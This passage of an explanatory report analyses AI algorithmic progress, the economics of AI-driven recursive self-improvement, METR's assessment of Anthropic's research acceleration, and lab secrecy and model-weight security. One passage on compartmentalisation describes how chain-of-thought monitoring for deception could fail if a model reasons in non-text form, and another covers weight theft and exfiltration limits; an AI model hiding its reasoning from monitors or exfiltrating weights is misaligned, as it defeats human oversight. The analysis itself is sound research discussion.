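The ratio is 15 at 10¹⁶ operations and about 3,200 at 10²². The new model is therefore equivalent to an LSTM trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about three billion times the old budget. How much of this the lab owes to the new architecture depends on which change it is imagined to have made first:

| Order of the changes | Due to the transformer | Due to compute |
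|---|---|---|
| Transformer first, then a million times the compute | 15× (12%) | 210 million× (88%) |
| A million times the compute first, then the transformer | 3,200× (37%) | 1 million× (63%) |

The percentages are on a logarithmic scale. Both rows start and finish with the same models, and neither order is more correct. A factor of about 210 exists only because the lab made both changes. Neither an LSTM with more compute nor a transformer on the old budget would have produced it.

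Ho and colleagues average over the possible orders in such cases, which here would give the transformer 25%. In their own data, this method attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute. Averaging is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't show what compute would have achieved if methods had stayed the same.

The numbers in the example are rough because they are extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter smaller, the total saving would fall from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, and if it were a quarter larger, the saving would rise to 35,860-fold.

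The same effect makes progress in methods look steadier than it is. As compute budgets grow, a transformer's advantage over an LSTM increases every year, even if nobody improves either. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one modern type of transformer would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but would keep a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

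This partly supports the broad claim, because scaling has needed fewer new ideas than the yearly figures suggest. It also means that one of those ideas was a new architecture, and that gains from methods will shrink if compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) therefore treats the finding as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

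### What methods achieve at a fixed scale

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with fixed hardware, so faster times don't come from growth in compute. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a set loss as quickly as they can. According to METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

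METR classified each record by where its main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Most of the progress therefore came from known ideas. For example, one contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released software tool. The contest also produced one major invention, an optimiser called Muon (an optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch), which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

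A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.6-fold a year. But the starting code was in the style of GPT-2, so many early records only caught up with published research. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach spreads the gain over the years since 2019 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Allowing for better data raises this to about 2.2-fold.

These rates show that methods improve even at constant scale, though more slowly than most estimates for frontier models. Gundlach found no contest entry whose advantage clearly grew with compute, and the contest's founder thinks some of the tricks won't work in larger models. The record also omits failed attempts. Four entries credit an AI agent alongside a person. In a later note, METR warned that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, partly because people mostly report the successes.

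### Whether progress has sped up

Reasoning models offer a test of what a new method can do at the frontier, because they arrived while the largest training runs were growing at roughly their usual rate. The April 2026 study of acceleration by Epoch AI covered four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index built from several mathematics tests
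- an index built from the programming test WeirdML

The mathematics index had to combine tests of very different difficulty. Epoch gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It chose the values that best fitted the results if a model's chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

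A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It first fitted them to early models and compared their forecasts with the results of the next six months, then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the comparison. A curve that fits past results closely but forecasts badly does poorly on this test.

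Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, forecast that progress best. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the results don't establish whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up.

The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* interprets the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 as a sign that capability depends less on compute than people had believed, because companies can discover methods such as RL that use only a fraction of their training compute. That holds only until developers scale the new method up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, but with a much higher cost per answer. Reasoning thus resembles the transformer in the worked example, because people had to discover the method and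 its value then depended on how much compute they gave it.

### How the large labs divide their effort

The labs' budgets are better evidence of their strategy than their public statements are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and other research runs rather than to the final training runs of its released models.

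Many of OpenAI's experiments prepare for larger runs, for instance by measuring scaling curves or testing whether a recipe stays stable, so its spending on them is not clear evidence that it is betting on ideas over size. Research itself also uses a lot of compute, and OpenAI could not have put all of that compute into one giant run without giving up the methods that would make the run worthwhile. A company can also spend a year mostly on experiments without having given up on size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued after GPT-4.5 that the race to scale up pretraining was not over.

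Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in December 2025 that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expects AGI to need both. He has also said that the company must push scaling as far as it will go, because scaled-up models will be at least a key part of an AGI and might be all of it. He did not specify whether he was counting staff, compute or money, so the statement is better evidence of his attitude than of the company's budget.

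Anthropic puts the most emphasis on scale, and Amodei told Patel that clever techniques matter little. But in 2025 he guessed that better algorithms produced about a fourfold gain each year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes. That is nearly as much as the growth in compute for the largest training runs. The two statements are compatible if he means that a well-funded staff can make steady improvements without any single brilliant idea. Good data and numerical stability, two of the ingredients on his list, also take research to improve.

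Meta changed course after its Llama 4 models were poorly received in April 2025. It postponed Behemoth, the largest of them, and paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth over $100 million. It also kept increasing its spending on data centres. Meta evidently thought that it lacked skilled people and good data as well as compute, which fits the evidence that data has driven much of the progress. But it was recruiting people who already knew how to train leading models, so its spending is not evidence that it expected to need a different paradigm.

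Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in a 2026 talk. He said he would bet that there is "another new architecture" that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, and that he would use AI to help look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI. The words Marcus quotes don't support so strong a reading, because Altman could believe such an architecture exists and still expect present methods to reach AGI at greater cost. But if Altman is right, a company that only enlarges its present models is passing up a very large saving.

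### Why a lab short of compute bets on ideas

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can't catch up by scaling. If both increase their training runs fivefold a year, the smaller lab stays about 17 months behind as long as their methods are equally good. A new method that needed only a tenth of the compute would close that gap at once. The richer lab would also benefit from such a method, but it has the safer option of buying more chips. This helps explain why companies such as Safe Superintelligence and AMI emphasize research when they describe themselves.

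American export controls prevent Chinese developers from buying many of the best chips, and these developers show some of the same pattern. Millidge lists a new attention design from DeepSeek among the first substantial changes in architecture after several years in which labs mainly added parameters and data. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, the two large models that used the Muon optimiser, also came from Chinese companies. The pattern may be partly an illusion, because these companies publish their methods and the leading American ones mostly don't.

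Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight old graphics processors, which even a small lab could afford. The experiments showed that the transformer scales better than the LSTM, but not whether the total gain at 2023 budgets would be a factor of hundreds or tens of thousands. Gundlach's team points out that a method might even make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a small lab would probably discard it.

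A small lab would also benefit least from the methods that matter most at scale. On the fitted curves, the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 220 for a lab that trains with 10¹⁹ operations, and by a factor of 3,200 for one that trains with 10²². If a small lab finds the next method of this kind, any larger lab that learns of it will gain more from it than the small lab does.

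## 2026: whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves

Most objections to scaling don't refute the indirect claim. Its supporters can accept that present methods lack some principle of learning, because they only need scaling to produce an AI researcher good enough to find it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. The present version of the argument requires less, since the machine only has to be good at AI research.

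AI research suits present models fairly well. Much of it is programming, and a program can score many of the results, for instance by training a small model with a new method and measuring its loss. Mathematics, where RL has gone furthest, also allows automatic checking. But a training run takes much longer and costs much more than checking a proof by computer, and deciding what to try is a separate skill. A lab could therefore use AI to double its pace of routine improvements and still never find the missing principle.

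### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which AI research would speed itself up. It defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if it continues without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

The simplest case is a lab where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns applies here too, with total research input R in place of experimental compute:

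dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the efficiency of the lab's methods, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next. If doubling A also doubles the research that the AI systems can do, R grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, in which case each doubling of research input eventually yields more than one doubling of efficiency.

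If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after about three and a half years. In reality, some limit that the equation leaves out would slow growth before then. If β is 2 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first four take 15 years. Full automation therefore isn't enough for an explosion, contrary to what Good thought.

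At present AI systems do only part of the research, and the condition has three factors:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate the return to research at 1, because methods had improved about threefold a year while staff and experimental compute had also roughly tripled. From the relation between index scores and training compute, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 more points are enough to double a lab's research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15% more productive.

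The team's evidence suggested a weaker effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. The team thinks that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would mean that productivity rose only 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was getting stronger but could not yet sustain itself.

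That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research input only triples, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the same 9% would exceed it. A rapid increase in the compute that labs give to AI agents would instead lower the return and raise the threshold, because each gain in efficiency would have taken more research input.

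### Diminishing returns, experiments and many copies

In most industries, ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI also find diminishing returns, so some of what AI systems contribute will only replace growth in research that companies can no longer get by hiring people and buying chips.

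Experiments are the next constraint. An AI system may write the code for a training run in minutes, but if each run takes a week and depends on the result of the previous one, the lab can still do only about 50 a year. Labs already use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

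Running many copies of a model helps when they can divide up the work. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which they could work on without waiting for a training run. In AI research, agents and experiments share the same supply of chips, so adding agents can leave fewer chips to test their ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate, from old data, that a one-point gain on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If a lab divides its research budget sensibly, the gain in research effort per point is that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI agents. To reach the 15% threshold, agents would need half the budget at the higher estimate and all of it at the lower. With a return to research of 2.1, a quarter to a half would be enough. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute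 used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share is.

AI systems will also help more with some parts of the work than with others. Suppose training has two components that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.1, so efficiency improves 1.8-fold. Even if that component became free, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which a self-sustaining acceleration begins and then dies out as the component AI hasn't improved comes to dominate the total cost. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a model run faster, and smaller gains in the design of new architectures.

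A lab might also find better algorithms faster than it can use them. Gundlach and colleagues showed that the largest gains in efficiency appeared only at large scale. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² unless the lab gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this limit may look stricter in past data than it really is, because researchers who expected ever larger compute budgets had little reason to look for methods that work best on small ones.

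However, compute can also grow. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to train still better models. This loop can speed up progress even if the purely algorithmic one is too weak, although the factories and power stations it needs take time to build.

### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. The Decoder notes that the company itself thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much more research the extra code might represent. He uses a standard production function from economics:

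research output = (code)^β · (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

The result is sensitive to β. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding, the gain would be 1.9-fold, and at 70% it would be 4.3-fold. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable. He also assumes that AI helps only with code, that the new code is as useful per line as the old, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

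The answer depends little on the exact formula. When Kwa varied how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, it stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range. He could also rule out the case where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. In that case, a researcher who split their time evenly between the two could at most double both, even if coding took no time, but Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold.

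The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, by the central estimate. Dividing by that figure leaves 4.4 times as much code and about 2.1 times the output. Staff may also write programs they would otherwise not have bothered with, such as one that diagrams a project's tasks. These add lines of code but contribute little to research. Kwa's own central estimate, allowing for these doubts, is about 2.5.

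This gain is in researchers' output. The lab's overall progress speeds up by less because it also depends on compute. To estimate the overall speed-up, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold gain for researchers then becomes a 1.77-fold speed-up in research and development. A twofold speed-up would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive.

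Applying these gains to the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 gives a rough idea of how strong the loop was in mid-2026:

| Gain in research effort | Gain per index point | Shortfall if methods improve 3-fold a year | Shortfall if they improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (staff estimates) | 9% | 1.8× | none |
| 2.83× (Kwa, researchers alone) | 7% | 2.4× | 1.1× |
| 1.77× (Kwa, allowing for compute) | 4% | 4.3× | 2.1× |

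The shortfall is how many times stronger the effect of capability on research would have to be. The last row is the most appropriate because the model's input is the gain in total research effort, not in the work of the staff alone. The loop was too weak by that measure, even under the more favourable assumption about methods.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. Its staff had spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, pretraining and RL efficiency records, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

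NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In May, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic, judging that the company had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

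The assessment's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR compared this with other estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
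| METR, benchmark trend | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) | AECI, including unreleased models |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2× (1.3–3×) | Well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× | Benchmark progress, without the newest internal models |
| Anthropic staff, informal polls | about 12× | Their own productivity with the best internal model |

METR's judgement has a wider range than the benchmark trend because it allows for errors that the statistics leave out, such as a poor choice of index. The difference between 1.9 and 1.7 comes from new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October.

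The polls are much weaker evidence. Staff answered quickly on Slack, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already warned in its survey of technical workers that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers believed AI made them about 20% faster when it made them about 20% slower. The polls may be more useful as a trend, since the reported gain had doubled within a few months.

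METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though compute was still growing and contributing to progress as before. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better methods account for 45% of the industry's growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If the same was true of Anthropic, and AECI rises in proportion to that growth, an overall pace 1.9 times as fast means that Anthropic's methods were improving about three times as fast as before. The yearly gain in effective compute from better methods would then have risen from 3-fold to roughly 27-fold.

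Kwa's estimate implies a smaller effect. A 1.77-fold speed-up in research, applied only to the 45%, raises the overall pace 1.35-fold, near the bottom of METR's range. Newer models may account for the difference, since Kwa's figures come from the second quarter and METR's conclusion is about October. AECI may also exaggerate the acceleration. METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

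METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration in October came from the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8-fold. In its summary, METR claims only that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, and adds that other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. The attribution is the least secure of the main findings because nobody can observe the same company without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

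The team did not initially expect this result. uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because, with diminishing returns and a dependence on compute, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this finding.

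Research can double in pace without becoming a self-sustaining acceleration. If a lab adopts a tool that permanently doubles its research output, progress speeds up and then holds at the faster rate, or slows as ideas become harder to find. A self-sustaining acceleration would require the rate to keep rising while staff and compute stayed constant. Anthropic's use of these inputs was growing throughout, so METR's benchmark trend is consistent with either explanation.

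Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. The report should be valuable if it gives the share of research spending that goes to AI agents, one of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues asked the labs to publish.

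### The sceptics' case and the replies

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence. He thinks that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive figures such as the growth in code, and that labs may need better AI just to maintain their present pace.

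Naam's chart of the loop cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate a shortfall of less than twofold. If Naam kept their 15% threshold, his figure implies that a 16-point gain in the index raised research output only 1.3- to 1.6-fold. That is somewhat below Kwa's 1.77 and far below what staff reported. The disagreement is largely about how much useful research the extra code and the staff estimates represent. The labs could measure this better than outsiders.

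Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report is strong evidence against this, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress was steady apart from one step up with Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models no longer fit that pattern. Informed forecasters had also expected less acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

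These misses are a reason to be less confident that progress will be slow, but they don't refute Naam's argument about the strength of the loop. Progress can accelerate because researchers are quickly handing more tasks over to AI, and that shift ends once they have handed over everything the models can do. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation possible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, but the remaining tasks are likely to be those that depend most on judgement.

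A better reply to Naam is that the strength of the loop isn't constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points understates the effect of the latest point. If the staff's reported gain doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, that doubling would mean a 1.46-fold gain in research effort under Greenblatt's formula. To meet the 15% threshold, the two models could then be no more than about 2.5 points apart. The polls are too weak for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that an average from early 2026 could soon be out of date.

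### New principles or many small gains

This evidence includes no public example of an AI system discovering a new principle of learning. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR's view was that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In April, Anthropic had said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution, not research judgement.

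Tests of the models show a similar pattern. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Some evidence suggests that their judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's research choices with those of its own researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. These choices concerned the next step in an existing project, which is a much smaller task than inventing the transformer.

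Under the broad claim, many small gains could be enough if present methods only need to become more efficient, but not if Sutskever is right that models generalise badly for a fundamental reason. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI researchers will keep raising benchmark scores while making little progress on "taste" or on learning efficiently in new environments. In their model, the feedback loop can then accelerate in programming and mathematics while abilities that matter elsewhere improve slowly. METR's measurements would look much the same even if this happened, because AECI favours checkable tasks.

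Faster routine work could still help with the search for a new principle, because researchers would lose less time on each failed idea. Suppose a new architecture shows its advantage only in training runs of at least 10²² operations. Testing a thousand candidates would take 10²⁵ operations, about 2% of the compute in the largest known training run, and a large lab could easily do this if AI systems wrote the code. If the advantage appeared only at 10²⁴, the same search would take twice the compute of that largest run. AI agents could then propose ideas far faster than the lab could test them, and progress would depend on the agents' ability to guess which ideas were worth testing.

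Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a system built for narrow optimisation might overcome this limit. While trying to raise a benchmark score, it could discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that lets a model keep updating its weights during use. That would supply the continual learning that Patel and Sutskever consider missing, and the gains would spread to work for which nobody can write a test. The clearest sign that a lab had found such a method would be a model that needed far less data to learn an unfamiliar job. Outsiders could check this without seeing how the lab had trained the model.

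## 2018–2026: what the labs keep secret from the public and from their own staff

A lab that discovered such a method could keep the resulting model to itself, leaving outsiders nothing to check. Until about 2020, the leading AI companies published most of their best ideas, including the transformer. They now treat training methods as trade secrets, and some hide them from most of their own employees. Outsiders can estimate a company's compute from chip sales, power supplies and satellite photographs of its data centres, but they have no comparable way to judge its unpublished ideas. Secrecy is therefore a much bigger problem if progress depends on ideas than if it depends on compute.

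### From publication to trade secrets

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small safety group that Yudkowsky helped found, adopted the strictest early policy. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep its results internal unless it specifically decided to publish them. He wanted researchers to think without first asking whether an idea might help someone build a dangerous system. Two years later, MIRI reported that this line of research had largely failed. Because MIRI had published so little, other researchers could learn almost nothing from the failure.

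OpenAI became secretive more gradually. It warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and in 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. But it described how it had trained GPT-2, and later GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023 left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Knowing GPT-4's size would not have helped anyone misuse it, so keeping it secret could improve safety mainly by slowing down rivals, which OpenAI already had a competitive reason to do.

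Amodei had already kept some of his ideas private. He told Patel in 2023 that he had shown his document about the "big blob of compute" to only a few people, and other documents to almost no one. He had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, kept the idea secret and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty. In the same interview, Amodei predicted that a shortage of data would not stop scaling, but he declined to go into the details, so listeners could not assess his main evidence.

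Other companies also began to publish less. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any results of its safety tests, and OpenAI for publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 for what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may reflect new questions and newly added companies.

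Some researchers will no longer describe even the general direction of their work. When Patel asked Sutskever how a model could learn as efficiently as a person, he replied that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", according to The Decoder.

### How compartmentalisation works

Hiding a method from the public is of limited use if everyone in the company knows it, because researchers change jobs and talk to friends. Some companies therefore use compartmentalisation, which limits knowledge of a project to the staff who need it. The best-known example of compartmentalisation is the Manhattan Project, whose military head, Leslie Groves, wanted people to know whatever their job required and nothing else.

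OpenAI also limited what its own staff knew about the work that led to o1. Reuters reported in July 2024 that few people even inside the company knew how the project, code-named Strawberry, worked. A year later, the Financial Times described the system, known as "tenting", in which staff had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and controlled entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources.

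A tent is mostly a set of permissions. Suppose a lab finds a way to train models on less data. Managers choose who will work on it and give only those people access to the code, documents, chat channels and experiment records. New members need approval and a briefing on the method and what they may tell others. Colleagues outside the group get only what their own work requires. The team in charge of large training runs might receive a finished program with a few settings to choose, while the product team receives the trained model without learning what is new about it.

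The main advantage is that fewer people can leak the secret. If each person who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret known to 1,000 people will almost certainly get out within the year, while one known to 20 has an 82% chance of staying secret. And if separate groups hold different secrets, one careless or dishonest employee can't leak them all.

When a lab keeps research secret from its own staff, they can't combine ideas they haven't heard of. Some gains appear only when a lab makes two changes together, as happened with the transformer and larger compute budgets. If two groups each hold half of such a combination, only someone with access to both is likely to notice it. Groups may also repeat each other's failed experiments. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on a regular meeting where scientists from all its divisions could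 discuss the bomb. The meeting helped the work, but Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists with wide access, was spying for the Soviet Union.

Compartmentalisation can also make work more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the army had not told staff at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, what the uranium was for. They were preparing to store it in ways that could have started a chain reaction, and Los Alamos had to get permission to explain the danger to them. An AI lab could make a similar mistake. Safety teams often read a model's chain of thought for signs of deception. If a secret new architecture did part of its reasoning in numbers that never appear as text, a safety team that hadn't been told about it might keep relying on a check that no longer worked.

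Directors may know less than safety staff. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. ChatGPT was a public product, so the board found out within hours. A board could take much longer to learn about a model that the company uses only for its own research.

### Stealing a model and stealing a method

A lab has to protect both its model's weights and its algorithmic secrets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods used to build the model, including how the lab chose its data and which approaches didn't work.

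*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, deals with the first kind. It describes 38 ways of stealing weights and five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most attacks by the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access. Anthropic had a "two key" system for access to its weights by 2023, but Amodei told Patel that the company's security could not yet stop a very determined state.

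In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting model weights. He expected the weights of 2024 models to be out of date soon, but thought researchers were already developing the methods that would later produce AGI. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that some talked about them at parties. He estimated algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, so a two-year lead in methods would be worth ten times as much compute. His warning that China would obtain the key breakthroughs within one to two years is hard to check, because a stolen idea can look just like an independent discovery.

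The two kinds of secret need different defences, as the case of a method that cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of five shows:

| | Stolen weights | Stolen method |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief has to take | Hundreds of gigabytes or more | Perhaps a page of notes, or an idea someone remembers |
| What the thief still needs | Chips to run the model | Chips, data and staff to train a new one |
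| What the thief saves | The whole cost of one training run | Four fifths of the cost of every later run |
| How long it stays useful | Until better models replace it | Until a better method replaces it |

A lab can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At 100 kilobytes a second, the largest Llama 3.1 model, at 800 gigabytes, would take about three months to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't protect a page of notes, which is small enough to copy quickly. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors said he had pasted the contents into a note-taking program and uploaded them as PDF files.

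Whether a stolen model or a stolen training method is worth more also depends on who steals it. A country with few chips gains little from a method that reduces the compute needed for training if it still has too few chips to use it, but it might still be able to run a stolen model. A rival lab with large data centres gains more from the method.

### What a fivefold gain hides

If compute decides which company leads, companies can hide little about where they stand. A company can conceal the exact size of a training run, but not the power station beside its data centre or the tens of billions of dollars in its accounts. Outsiders can at least calculate the largest run the site could support. They know less about how a company divides its chips between pretraining, RL, experiments and serving customers, so they still disagree about how much compute goes into RL.

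A fivefold gain in efficiency weakens even this estimate. The lab that has the method can use 10²⁶ operations to match a model that would take other labs 5 × 10²⁶, about the size of the largest known training run. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, so an outsider who judges the lab by its compute will think it is a year behind where it is. The lab can instead use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to match an ordinary 10²⁶-operation model, and so stay below the threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

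If a rival's effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the rival will make up for a secret worth five times as much compute in about eight months, without learning it. The lab with the secret stays eight months ahead as long as it improves at the same rate. Three such secrets would be worth 125 times as much compute, or a lead of two years, if their gains multiplied fully. In practice, gains often overlap, as those from better text and better recipes did in the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment. A method that steepened the learning curve would be worth more each year.

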